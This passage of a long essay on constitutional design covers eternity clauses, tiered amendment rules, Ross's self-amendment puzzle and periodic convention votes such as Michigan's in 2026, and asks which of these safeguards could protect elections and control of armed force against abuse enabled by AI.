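An unamendable core could reassure people that reform will not go too far, or it could prevent a reform the country needs to survive. Contiades and Fotiadou argue that the effect depends on what else makes amendment hard, including hostility between parties and the habits of judges. A protected core may provide reassurance where parties cooperate and can amend the rest of the constitution, but it adds another obstacle where distrust already blocks most amendments.

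They illustrate the benefit with a 1910 speech in Athens, in which the politician Eleftherios Venizelos told a crowd that Greece would elect an assembly to revise the constitution. The crowd shouted for a constituent assembly, which could have abolished the monarchy. Venizelos repeated "revision" until the crowd fell silent. By leaving the monarchy alone, he avoided a conflict that could have sunk his other reforms. The monarchy lasted only until 1924, when Greece first abolished it.

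Greece and Portugal had extensive social rights in their constitutions, though not in their eternity clauses, but could not afford to honour them in full during the financial crisis after 2008. Contiades and Fotiadou think the prominence of these rights increased the damage to the constitution without protecting the people who relied on them. A permanent right to a job or an income could fail in the same way in an economy transformed by AI.

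This evidence, a few cases and a classification of political systems, does not show whether countries with eternity clauses survive crises more often than countries without them. Switzerland, Denmark and Ireland, where voters have the final say on amendments, have done without such clauses.

### Repealing the lock first

Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 parliament amended the list of unamendable principles to remove it. Nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. Roznai regards this kind of manoeuvre as a fraud on the constitution and thinks courts should treat every unamendable clause as protecting itself. Drafters can prevent this more reliably by stating that the clause itself cannot be amended.

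Portugal's manoeuvre was also useful. By 1989 the country belonged to the European Community and few of its politicians still wanted a socialist economy. The drafters had considered the principle permanent, but it was out of date after 13 years, and stronger protection would have kept it in place. An incumbent can use the same method for worse ends. El Salvador's ruling party did so in 2025, when it loosened the amendment rule before abolishing presidential term limits.

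### Courts that serve the incumbent

Honduras tried harder than almost any other country to make a rule permanent. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, made that limit unamendable and required any official who proposed changing it to leave office. In December 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015 the reconstituted chamber set aside the ban on re-election, ruling that it violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. Hernández, who had become president in 2014, won a second term in 2017 after a count so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new election.

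Bolivia's limit of two consecutive terms was amendable, and in February 2016 President Evo Morales asked voters to relax it. About 51% voted no. In November 2017 the constitutional tribunal let him run anyway, holding that the American Convention on Human Rights gave him a right to stand for office that outranked the constitution's limit. Voters had elected the judges, but only from candidates selected by a legislature that Morales's party dominated. He ran in 2019 and resigned that November, after a disputed count, mass protests and the loss of the army's support. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that there is no right to indefinite re-election.

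The Honduran and Bolivian courts placed a higher principle above the constitutional text, as the Indian and Colombian courts did when they blocked amendments. Colombia's court used this reasoning to stop Uribe from running again, while the courts in Honduras and Bolivia used it to let Hernández and Morales run. The judges differed in their independence, so a country that adopts a permanent clause needs to protect its rules for appointing and dismissing judges just as strongly.

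### Replacing the whole constitution

An unamendable clause can still be removed by replacing the whole constitution. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt another constitution. This is consistent with Roznai's view that the people remain unbound by such clauses, but someone still has to organise their decision and count the votes.

A leader who cannot amend a clause may claim to speak for the people, the only authority that can override it. In 1999 Venezuela's new president, Hugo Chávez, called a referendum on electing a constituent assembly, although the existing constitution had no procedure for one. The Supreme Court had allowed such a vote by appealing to the people's power to create a constitution. Chávez's supporters then won more than 90% of the assembly's seats, and the new constitution lengthened the presidential term and allowed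 immediate re-election.

### Which protections against AI-enabled abuse could be permanent?

The two-error calculation gives a rough idea of when an unamendable clause is worthwhile. Such a clause reduces a, the chance that a needed correction passes, to zero. If λ is 0.02, the yearly loss from missed corrections rises from 0.016 under a three-quarters rule to 0.020. The clause is better than that rule if it lowers b, the chance that an attempt at capture succeeds, by more than one percentage point. If λ is 0.2, it has to lower b by more than ten points. Unamendable clauses therefore suit principles that will rarely need correction, and only where independent courts can enforce them.

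None of the scholars discussed here proposes a permanent clause on AI, and Komaitis does not ask for his rule on human responsibility in Greece to be unamendable. The following wordings and tests are hypothetical.

Suppose a clause guarantees that voters can replace their government in a free election at least every five years. More capable AI would not make that guarantee a mistake. Even if AI systems ran ministries better than officials do, people would still need a way to remove whoever set the systems' goals.

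The question of who may vote is harder to settle permanently. If people came to believe that some AI systems had interests of their own and deserved a vote, a permanent rule that only humans may vote would be an injustice that no amendment could correct. A permanent rule giving every legal person an equal vote could be far more dangerous. If the law ever recognised AI systems as persons, the owner of a large data centre could copy one until its copies outnumbered the human voters.

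Drafters could permanently entrench elections and a rule that nobody may create or control other voters to multiply their own vote. The rule would cover bribed humans as well as copied software. The definition of the electorate would stay amendable, but only by a demanding procedure, because an incumbent could otherwise enfranchise systems it secretly controlled.

Constitutions put elected civilians in charge of the army so that generals cannot seize power. If AI systems replaced most soldiers, the greater danger might be an elected leader whose forces never refused an order. An unamendable duty to obey the civilian government would then help that leader instead of restraining them. Requiring civilian control would also offer little protection, since the head of a company that ran the army's software is a civilian too.

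A more durable rule would forbid any one person or organisation from having sole control of armed force, and would require an elected body to consent to its use. Germany already requires parliament to approve deployments of the armed forces abroad, as the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in its Lisbon ruling. A permanent version would need an exception for sudden attacks, with a short deadline for approval, and an ordinary law could set the details. The rule would still make sense if AI systems gained legal standing, because it would restrict both human and AI control of force.

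An unamendable clause could require a human to make every decision to imprison someone or use force against them. Of the candidate clauses, this is the most likely to work less well as technology changes. If AI systems became much more accurate than judges at determining guilt, the rule could keep innocent people in prison. The human decision could also become a formality, like the officer's approval of each strike.

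The rights to be given reasons for a decision, to have it independently reviewed and to have a party accountable for it could be permanent, because they apply whether a person or a machine decides. The requirement that the accountable party be human could be strongly protected but still amendable. Removing it too early would let officials blame a machine that no court can meaningfully punish, but making it permanent would assume that courts will never be able to meaningfully punish machines.

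German courts might reach part of this result without a new clause. The Federal Constitutional Court has long held that the state violates human dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. A prisoner sentenced by an automated system without reasons or review could argue that the state had done this, and no amendment could take that argument away.

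## Can some provisions be made harder to change than others?

Albert prefers very demanding amendment procedures to unamendable clauses, and a constitution can apply such procedures to only some of its provisions. Under a tiered design, different parts have different amendment procedures, so legislators can correct a technical detail quickly but need much broader agreement to change how elections work.

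Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that a single moderate threshold for all amendments may be too high for routine corrections and still too low to stop a leader with a temporary majority. They would make most provisions fairly easy to amend and heavily protect a small core. They also expect easier amendment to make politicians less likely to attack judges out of frustration.

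Setting separate thresholds for technical details and the core could cut the loss in the two-error calculation to about a third. With one correction needed every five years, the best single threshold was two thirds, with a yearly loss of 0.120. Suppose that nine in ten of those corrections concern technical details, and that capture is possible only through the core. If a simple majority can amend the details and three quarters must approve changes to the core, the yearly loss is 0.042, with 0.018 from missed corrections to the details, 0.016 from missed corrections to the core and 0.008 from capture.

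Dixon and Landau prefer only two tiers of amendment rules, not counting replacement of the whole constitution, partly so that citizens can understand them. They warn against relying on supermajorities alone, because a dominant party may have one. In Hungary in 2010, Fidesz won more than two thirds of the seats with just over half the vote. Kovács and Tóth, in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, count ten changes to the constitution within half a year, including one that cut the Constitutional Court's powers.

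For the upper tier, Dixon and Landau suggest adding a referendum, a second vote after an election, or a rule that each amendment cover only one subject. They aim for a "speed bump" that slows some antidemocratic projects and deters others, and do not expect any design to stop every abuse.

### South Africa's section 74

Section 74 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* gives the strongest protection to section 1, which lists the country's founding values, including human dignity, racial equality, the rule of law, universal adult suffrage and regular multi-party elections. An amendment to section 1 needs the support of 75% of the National Assembly (300 of 400 members) and six of the nine provinces in the National Council of Provinces, the upper house.

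The Bill of Rights has slightly less protection. Amending it requires the support of two thirds of the Assembly, or 267 members, and, again, six provinces.

Amending any other provision also requires 267 votes in the Assembly. The provinces vote only if the amendment affects their Council, alters provincial boundaries, powers, functions or institutions, or changes a provision specifically about provincial matters. If the amendment concerns only particular provinces, their legislatures must approve it too.

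South Africa's lowest tier is therefore stricter than the easy default that Dixon and Landau recommend. Correcting a definition of AI in this constitution would take as many Assembly votes as amending the right to free speech. At every tier, sponsors must also publish an amendment at least 30 days before introducing it, and the Assembly must normally wait another 30 days before voting, so Germany's eight-day amendment would have been impossible under these rules.

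The 75% tier has mattered in practice. In 2004 the African National Congress won 279 seats, enough for the two-thirds vote that most amendments need in the Assembly but 21 short of what it needed to change the founding values. In 2024 it won only 159, so under the same thresholds it needed over 100 votes from other parties to reach two-thirds.

### Canada's five procedures

Canada assigns amendments to procedures mainly by subject. The Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982* contains these five:

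| Subject | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court, the amendment rule and a few other matters | Parliament and all ten provincial legislatures |
| Anything without a procedure of its own | Parliament and seven provinces with at least half the population |
| Matters that apply to some provinces only, such as a shared border | Parliament and the provinces affected |
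| The federal executive and the houses of Parliament, with exceptions | Parliament alone |
| A province's own constitution, with exceptions | That province's legislature alone |

Canada's general amending procedure is known as the "7/50 formula", according to the Government of Canada's *Procedure for Amending the Constitution of Canada*. Under this formula, four provinces can block an amendment, and so can Ontario and Quebec together, because they have more than half the population. Where unanimity is required, Prince Edward Island can block an amendment even though it has less than 1% of the population.

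Combining subjects from different tiers can make the whole package harder to pass. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 included some changes that needed only seven provinces and others that needed all ten. Governments treated the whole package as needing unanimity and also applied the general procedure's three-year deadline. It failed in 1990 because Manitoba and Newfoundland had not approved it in time. Dixon and Landau favour single-subject rules mainly because leaders hide harmful changes among popular ones, but such a rule could also have allowed the changes that needed only seven provinces to pass separately.

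### What belongs in the top tier?

Dixon and Landau would reserve the top tier for the provisions that keep elections competitive, which they call the "democratic minimum core". This core includes free elections, freedom of speech and the press, the right to form parties, and limits on executive power. It also covers the independence of courts and of the bodies that run elections or regulate the media, because incumbents who want to stay in power often attack these institutions first.

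Some constitutions put much more in the top tier. Ecuador's has a very long list of rights, including environmental ones, and requires a constituent assembly for any amendment that restricts them. Many of these rights are valuable, but a constitution with a large part of its text in the top tier becomes rigid and loses the benefits of tiering.

A constitution can also make the wrong provisions hard to change. In California, citizens can put an "amendment" on the ballot by petition, but a "revision" must first pass the legislature with two thirds of the vote. The state's Supreme Court tends to classify changes to the structure of government as revisions, so in 2009 it treated a ballot measure that ended same-sex marriage in the state as an amendment and upheld it. Dixon and Landau think this approach is backwards, because a citizens' petition is most useful against politicians who protect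 their own power and most dangerous when a majority uses it against a minority.

The wording of the top tier matters as much as its contents. A government could suppress criticism without touching the free speech clause by taking control of the media regulator and the courts, then suing its critics for defamation. No list of protected articles would cover every way of doing this, so Dixon and Landau recommend a general standard, such as a ban on changes to the constitution's fundamental structure. They cite the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who found that Hungary's government could defend each of its changes by pointing to a similar law in another democracy, even though the changes were damaging in combination.

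They would still add a few precise rules, especially term limits, because the public can see at once when a leader breaks one.

### Who decides which tier applies?

Under Ecuador's constitution, the Constitutional Court decides which procedure each amendment must follow. The easiest procedure requires a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly. Changes to the state's fundamental structure require both the Assembly's approval and a referendum.

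In 2014 Ecuador's Constitutional Court allowed President Rafael Correa's allies to abolish presidential term limits by the easiest amendment procedure, a vote in the Assembly. It reasoned partly that the change expanded people's rights by giving voters more candidates to choose from. Correa controlled the Assembly, so he avoided a referendum that his opponents thought they could win. Large protests delayed the change until after the 2017 election, and Correa could not run in that election.

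The court's reasoning also made the decision hard to reverse. If abolishing term limits expanded rights, restoring them might restrict rights and require a constituent assembly. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, feared such a ruling and took a legally questionable shortcut by scheduling a referendum before the court could decide. In February 2018, voters restored the limits, undoing a change that had been made through the wrong amendment tier.

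An independent court can enforce the same kind of provision. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not on its own introduce advisory elections and fixed terms for senators, because these changes needed the 7/50 formula. The court considered how the changes would alter the Senate's role as well as which words they would replace.

Dixon and Landau suggest that courts under pressure compare a proposed change with the practice of other democracies. Colombia's court did so when it found that more than two four-year presidential terms were very unusual. This method would help less with AI at first, because few constitutions have provisions a court could use for comparison.

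If a court is too weak or too loyal to the government, the public may still enforce the tiers. Paraguay's constitution expressly allows only a constituent assembly to change the length of terms of office. But in 2017 the Senate approved presidential re-election by the easier route. After mass protests and pressure from the Catholic Church and the United States, the lower house rejected the proposal.

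### Protecting the amendment rule

In 1891, the American political scientist John Burgess called amendment rules "the most important part of a constitution" (Albert 2013, *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules?*). These rules matter because a majority too small to meet a high threshold can sometimes vote to lower it, as California's voters did for school bonds.

*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* finds this flaw in Israel, which has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution. Article 6 of the Basic Law on Jerusalem bars the transfer of authority to a foreign body. Since 2018, changing it has taken 80 of the 120 members of parliament. But Article 7, which sets that requirement, can be changed by 61. Suppose 65 members want to change Article 6:

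| Vote | Proposal | Needed | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change Article 6 | 80 | 65 | Fails |
| 2 | Lower the requirement in Article 7 to 61 | 61 | 65 | Passes |
| 3 | Change Article 6 | 61 | 65 | Passes |

Suppose a provision needs 80 votes to change, but the same parliament can change the rule that sets this threshold with 61. Parliament can first lower the threshold and then change the provision, so the real threshold is 61, the smaller of the two numbers. Portugal's politicians used the same two steps in 1989 to drop collective ownership from the constitution.

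Hungary had a similar gap. Its constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could repeal that requirement. Fidesz repealed it in July 2010 and adopted a new constitution with its own votes the following year.

The subsection of South Africa's constitution that sets a 75% threshold for amending the founding values also applies to itself, so a smaller majority cannot lower the threshold. It does not cover the subsection that protects the Bill of Rights, so that subsection seems to fall into the lowest tier. On that reading, 267 members of the Assembly could cut the majority needed there to amend the Bill of Rights from two thirds to one half. After that, 201 members could remove a right if six provinces agreed. The Assembly could not remove the provinces' vote without their consent, because that change would affect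 the National Council of Provinces. A court might also block these changes as an attack on section 1, which lists the advancement of human rights among the founding values.

Canada requires unanimity to change any of its amendment procedures, including the easy ones. This prevents a government from using an easier procedure to lower a threshold and then amending the provisions it protected, but it also lets one province block repairs to a procedure that works badly. A less drastic rule would make each threshold as hard to change as the provisions it protects. Even that would not stop a government from changing who votes on amendments, as South Africa's government did in the 1950s when it packed the Senate.

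### Ross's puzzle

Whether an amendment rule can authorise its own replacement at all is a puzzle that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross set out in 1969. Suppose clause A requires a two-thirds vote for any amendment, and two thirds of parliament vote to replace it with clause B, which requires three quarters. Following the account by Suber, in *Self-Application*, the argument that clause B is valid has three steps:

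1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, two thirds approve it.
2. Two thirds approved clause B.
3. Clause B is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if, and only if, three quarters approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first step. Even if the two clauses apply at different times, clause B gets its authority from clause A, so the argument still depends on clause A. Ross compared the problem to a father who orders his son to stop obeying him. If the son acts independently because of the order, he is still obeying his father, who could end that independence with another order.

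Ross's solution was to assume a deeper, unchangeable rule that tells people to obey the current amending authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In *A Fossilised Constitution?*, Afonso da Silva (2004) rejects this because Ross gives no reason to assume that rule rather than another. Afonso da Silva also cites the philosopher Norbert Hoerster, who imagined a community that had changed its amendment rule 99 times. Its members would care whether people accepted the latest version and would have no reason to look for the original rule.

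Like Roznai, Afonso da Silva treats the power to amend as delegated. He concludes that an amending body cannot legally change its own powers, even to make amendment harder. In his view, if the body replaces the amendment rule and everyone accepts the result, it has started a new legal order.

Suber thinks the contradiction is real but legally harmless, because law is whatever people accept as law. He counts 47 American states that have changed the amendment rules in their constitutions, and knows of no court that has struck down such a change. Denmark, Ross's own country, changed its amendment rule in 1953, when voters approved a constitution that lowered the share of the electorate needed to ratify an amendment from 45% to 40%.

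Suber's view fits this record better. But if acceptance decides what is law, a government can make an improper change lawful by getting judges and officials to accept it. Drafters should therefore state exactly how the amendment rule itself may change, so that officials can recognise a breach before they accept it.

### A three-tier sketch for AI

The following allocation is hypothetical. It assumes a single-chamber parliament of 100 members.

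| Tier | Provisions | Procedure | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Free elections, shared control of armed force, the existence of independent AI inspectors, all amendment procedures | 75 votes in each of two parliaments, with an election between them | 26 |
| Middle | The inspectors' appointment, budget and detailed powers | 67 votes, twice, six months apart | 34 |
| Bottom | Definitions of AI systems and technical limits on them | 51 votes, after 30 days of public comment | 50 |

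Rules on the inspectors appear in two tiers because a government with 67 seats could otherwise abolish them. It could then take sole control of the army's AI systems, possibly without anyone outside the government finding out. The top tier would guarantee that independent inspectors exist and can examine any system that controls armed force or counts votes. Parliament could still reorganise them through the middle tier, for example if they needed more engineers and fewer lawyers.

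Drafters could instead leave the definitions to ordinary law. Unlike ordinary law, the bottom tier requires a comment period and a majority of all members, so a government could not change a definition overnight with few members present.

### When a definition goes out of date

Suppose the bottom tier requires routine inspection of every military AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Within two years, developers learn to build equally capable systems with a tenth of that amount, and the army's newest systems fall below the threshold.

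Parliament could correct the number in about two months with 51 votes. If the limit were in the top tier, the correction would have to wait for an election, and 26 members could then block it. A five-year wait between revisions, like Greece's, could leave the limit useless for even longer.

An easy procedure for updating the limit does not help if the government prefers the outdated one and controls 51 seats. The inspectors would then have to rely on the top tier, which lets them examine any system that controls armed force, however it was trained. A court could enforce that guarantee without waiting for parliament.

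### When a government attacks the top tier from below

Now suppose a government with 55 seats wants the president to have sole control of armed drones. The top tier forbids any one person from having sole control of armed force, and the government is 20 votes short of changing it. So, as the earlier government did with "surveillance", it uses the bottom tier to define "armed force" as human soldiers and the weapons they operate, which leaves out the drones.

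Tiering could be worse than a single threshold if attempts at capture go through the bottom tier. In the two-error calculation, if those attempts succeed 30% of the time, as they do under simple majority, the yearly loss rises from 0.042 to 0.154, compared with 0.120 for a single two-thirds rule. With these invented numbers, tiering has a lower loss than the two-thirds rule only if such attempts succeed less than about 21% of the time.

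The best defence is to assign each amendment to a tier by its effect, as Canada's Supreme Court did, and to put that rule in the top tier. The new definition would then need 75 votes in two parliaments. Opposition members also need a way to take the question to court. South Africa allows one third of the Assembly to challenge a new Act within 30 days of the president's signature, and the court can suspend the Act while it decides. In the example, the 45 members outside the government would be more than enough to bring such a case.

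But opponents could use the same right to delay the urgent correction to the computing limit. The constitution could let amendments that only add limits on the state take effect immediately. Amendments that remove such limits, or restrict what citizens may do with AI, would wait for the court, which would have perhaps 60 days to rule. The court would have to treat an amendment that adds some limits on the state and removes others as one that removes them.

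This arrangement fails if the government controls the court, as Correa's did in Ecuador. The public would then have to recognise the violation without a judge's help, as Paraguayans did. A sentence such as "no one person may have sole control of armed force" would make that easier than a technical definition, but recognising the violation would help only if legislators, soldiers or protesters still had the power to refuse.

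## Should voters be asked at fixed intervals whether to rewrite the constitution?

A tiered design sets how many people must agree to a change, but it does not require anyone to propose one. Parliament can leave an outdated definition in place for decades even if 51 votes would correct it. Some constitutions address this with an automatic convention question, which asks voters at fixed intervals whether they want a convention to revise the whole text. The argument for it goes back to Thomas Jefferson.

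### Jefferson's nineteen years

On 6 September 1789 Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison arguing that one generation may not bind another. He held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and live off it but may not burden it for those who come after. He reasoned that a nation's debts should not outlive the people who incurred them, just as a man's debts should not follow his land once he is dead. He then applied the same argument to laws and constitutions.

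Jefferson still had to work out when a generation ends. If all its members came of age together at 21, they would live another 34 years on average by the mortality figures of the time, and their decisions could last that long. Real populations mix all ages, so he asked instead when most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society where that many people were born every year and died at those ages. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any given time would be dead after 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Enforcing a constitution for longer than that, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Whose constitution?* (Tremmel 2019), is "an act of force and not of right".

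Jefferson's method gives a longer interval when people live longer. If everyone voted from 18 and died at 82, with equal numbers at every age, half the voters would be replaced in 32 years. By the same reasoning, a constitution could bind people for much longer today than in 1789, even though technology now changes much faster.

Jefferson expected the objection that each generation can already repeal what it dislikes. He answered that a power of repeal is not enough, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal and factions get control of legislatures. Under a modern amendment rule, a blocking minority can likewise prevent a majority from repealing what it dislikes.

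### Madison's objections

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that a constitution that lapsed on a set date could leave the country without a lawful government if nobody had agreed on a successor. He argued that property would lose value as the date approached, since nobody could be sure which laws would protect it afterwards. He also thought frequent revision would create new factions and deprive the government of the respect that people give to old institutions.

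Madison pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. A war to repel an invader benefits people not yet born, so it is fair that they pay for part of it. He also defended tacit consent, the idea that people accept a constitution by not revoking it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would have no basis, because each new adult would have to agree to it separately.

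Madison had already criticised another of Jefferson's plans in Federalist 49, one of the 1788 essays in defence of the new US Constitution. Under that plan, two of Virginia's three branches of government could call a convention if each approved it by a two-thirds vote. Madison feared that this would stir up public passions, and that legislators, who were numerous and well known locally, would win seats in the convention and judge their own conduct. Federalist 50, which scholars usually attribute to him, considered reviews held at fixed intervals. Its main example was Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the government had kept to the constitution. Several members had led the parties whose acts they were reviewing, and the council split along the same party lines.

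By 1816 Jefferson had moved closer to Madison. In a letter to Samuel Kercheval, a Virginian who wanted to reform the state's constitution, he said he did not advocate "frequent and untried changes" and that people should put up with moderate defects. He still wanted each generation to have a chance to revise the constitution, every 19 or 20 years, but he now wrote of repairing it periodically rather than letting it expire.

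Most of Madison's objections are much weaker against a periodic vote than against expiry:

| Objection | If the constitution lapses | If voters are only asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in lawful authority | Serious | None, since the old text stays in force unless voters approve a new one |
| Insecure property and debts | Serious as the date approaches | Slight, unless a hostile convention looks likely |
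| Loss of respect for the constitution | Applies | Applies, but less |
| New factions and public anger | Applies | Applies when the vote is close |
| Silence already shows consent | Makes expiry unnecessary | Weak, because a vote is better evidence than silence |

Tremmel, a political scientist, shows that voters' failure to amend a constitution may be weak evidence that they consent to it. He imagines a constitution that voters can change only by a 75% majority, and a clause in it that between 67% and 74% of them have opposed for a century. The clause remains in force throughout, though most people never consented to it.

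The gap in authority matters most for protections against abuse. If a constitution lapses unless two thirds of a 100-seat parliament renew it, 34 members can end every protection in it by refusing to vote yes. A single expiring provision carries the same danger on a smaller scale. If voters are instead asked at fixed intervals whether to rewrite the constitution, the protections stay in force when no one acts.

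### Fourteen states that ask

Fourteen American states have an automatic convention question, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (2026)*:

| Interval | States |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire, Rhode Island |
| 16 years | Michigan |
| 20 years | Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio, Oklahoma |

The legislature does not have to vote to put the question on the ballot, which should prevent it from blocking the question, but in practice it sometimes still can. Oklahoma's officials, for example, have not put the question to voters since 1970.

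Voters used to say yes fairly often. Tremmel cites a 1970 count by the legal scholar Robert Martineau, who found 72 votes in the states' history, 29 of them successful. Only 21 conventions followed, because governments or legislatures resisted the other eight.

Voters have not called a constitutional convention through these questions since 2000. Ballotpedia lists 22 questions in 13 states between 2000 and 2022, all of which failed, with an average of about 64% voting against. The State of Rhode Island's *2024 General Election* (2024) records another rejection, by 62.4% to 37.6%, and Michigan's voters brought the total to 24 in 2026.

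One of the 24 failed even though more people voted yes than no. In Maryland in 2010, 48% of those who took part in the election voted for a convention, 40% voted against, and the rest skipped the question. Maryland requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so skipping the question had the same effect as voting no. This is a poor rule for a question that many voters overlook. Michigan had the same rule before 1960, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)*.

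### Michigan, 3 November 2026

Michigan's ballot asked whether elected delegates should meet in 2027 to draft a general revision of the state constitution. Voters would then approve or reject the draft. The current constitution dates from 1963 and requires the question every 16 years, starting in 1978.

According to Lupher's *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026?*, a yes vote would have led to a special primary in February 2027 and an election in May for 148 delegates, one from each of the 110 state House districts and 38 Senate districts. The delegates would have met in Lansing on 5 October 2027, according to the Citizens Research Council's *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026). If voters had rejected the draft, the 1963 constitution would have stayed in effect (WCMU, 2026).

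A convention could have considered almost anything. Lupher, who heads the non-partisan Citizens Research Council, lists term limits, the selection of judges, a graduated income tax, the death penalty, reproductive rights and the rules for amending the constitution as possible topics. Two leading Republicans, Aric Nesbitt in the state Senate and Matt Hall in the House, supported a convention.

The opposition was much broader and included groups on both sides of the abortion debate, Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, as well as business groups and labour unions. The coalition spent nearly $3 million, according to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*. It argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps overturning the abortion rights that voters had added in 2022. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce predicted years of uncertainty and gridlock.

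The Associated Press called the result at 9:40 on election night. With 15% of the votes counted, 75.5% were against a convention (Dailey, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, 2026). Michigan's canvassers certified the election on 23 November, with a record midterm turnout of more than 4.8 million (Michigan Secretary of State, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election*, 2026). Voters will next face the question in 2042.

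| Year | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 51% | 49% |
| 1978 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 1994 | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| 2010 | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| 2026, early count | 24.5% | 75.5% |

The 1961 vote led to the present constitution. At the time, the state's legislative districts were badly unequal in population and a recession had strained its budget, so many voters saw a problem that only a convention seemed likely to fix.

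### Why voters refuse

Michigan's voters often approve specific changes. On the same day in 2026 they approved limits on campaign spending by utilities and state contractors, and by Lupher's count they have adopted 45 of the 98 amendments put to them since 1963. Voters can read and judge a specific proposal, but they have to decide on a convention before they know who the delegates will be or what they will propose.

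An open agenda also gives groups that agree on little else a shared reason to oppose a convention. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of winning a change worth 3 and a 20% chance of losing a clause worth 10. Each expects to gain 1.5 and lose 2, so they all oppose the convention. The groups with the most to lose already have money, members and a clause to defend, while the people who might gain often don't know it yet.

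Parties and interest groups may also change sides as the balance of power shifts, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*. A party that expects to lose the election of delegates has good reason to wait another 16 years.

Few people pay attention to the question of whether to call a constitutional convention unless they already have something at stake. Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) reported that the state's question was hard to research because no real movement stood behind it. In January, *This November, say no to Proposal 1* (Hartsough and Kochmanski, 2026) noted that it was getting far fewer headlines than the other contests. An October poll found 51% of likely voters opposed and 26% in favour, which left almost a quarter on neither side a month before the election (CBS News, *Michigan voters oppose constitutional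 convention by nearly 2 to 1*, 2026). A voter who has not followed the debate can sensibly vote no, because that keeps a constitution whose faults she knows.

Some voters must also have refused because they were satisfied with their constitution. To that extent, the periodic question does what Jefferson wanted, since it replaces the tacit consent Madison relied on with an open vote. But legislators learn very little from the result about which clauses people would change if they could vote on each one separately.

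### Commissions that meet without a vote

Florida reviews its constitution every 20 years without first asking voters whether to do so. A 37-member Constitution Revision Commission holds hearings around the state and puts amendments on the ballot without the legislature's approval. It has met three times, in 1977–78, 1997–98 and 2017–18. Voters rejected all eight of its first proposals, adopted eight of nine in 1998 and adopted all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. In total, voters have adopted 15 of the commission's 24 proposals, whereas none of the 24 convention questions since 2000 has passed.

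One party can choose almost the whole commission if it holds the governorship and leads both legislative chambers, as Republicans did in 2017, because the governor appoints 15 members and the chambers' leaders appoint 18. The commission can also combine unrelated subjects in a single amendment. One 2018 amendment banned both offshore oil drilling and the use of e-cigarettes in indoor workplaces, so voters could not approve one ban without the other. In 2022 about 54% of voters voted to abolish the commission, but Florida requires 60% for an amendment, so it is due to meet again in 2037.

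Tremmel recommends a standing system of this general kind for the sake of fairness between generations. He worries that a very rigid constitution may prevent a generation from living under rules it chose, and may reduce its welfare because an old rule no longer works. Both concerns apply when citizens recognise that a clause harms them but cannot muster the majority needed to remove it.

He would have a reform commission meet about every 25 years, for at most a year, to propose changes to individual clauses. The commission would not draft a new constitution, so the country could never be left without one. He sees the fixed date as a remedy for status quo bias, people's tendency to keep existing arrangements without examining them. In his view, a commission that proposed only minor changes, or whose proposals voters rejected, would not have failed, because that generation would still have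 had its say.

Tremmel's commission could put amendments on the agenda, but it could not supply the votes to pass them. He wants its proposals to go through the ordinary amendment procedure, so in the United States 13 states could still block every one of them. The United States has had 18 rounds of amendment and Norway's constitution some 200 changes, a difference he attributes to the design of the two documents. If he is right, a commission would help the United States, where amendment is difficult, far less than Norway, which can already amend its constitution.

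Florida's commission is stronger because it bypasses the legislature. That also makes it more dangerous if its members abuse their power, and the 60% threshold is then the main check on them.

### Is any interval short enough for AI?

In 2010, 12 years before ChatGPT was released, Michigan asked its voters whether to rewrite the state constitution. AI systems took 14 months to master Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems. A ten-year interval between such votes is almost nine times as long as that, and a 20-year interval is 17 times as long.

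A correction may become necessary at any point between two votes, so the average wait for the next vote is half the interval, or eight years in Michigan, which votes every 16 years. Michigan's last convention took about two more years, from the vote in April 1961 to ratification in April 1963, for a total of about ten years. If AI makes one correction necessary every five years, as in the faster case of the two-error calculation, about three will become necessary in each 16-year interval.

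This assumes that voters say yes, and recent history suggests they won't. If each question had a 12% chance of success, independently of the others, a run of 24 refusals would happen about one time in 20, so the true chance is probably lower. Even at 12%, a state that asked every ten years would wait 83 years on average for a convention. The votes are not independent, and a crisis could change voters' minds quickly, but an automatic convention question is still an unreliable way to keep a clause on AI up to date.

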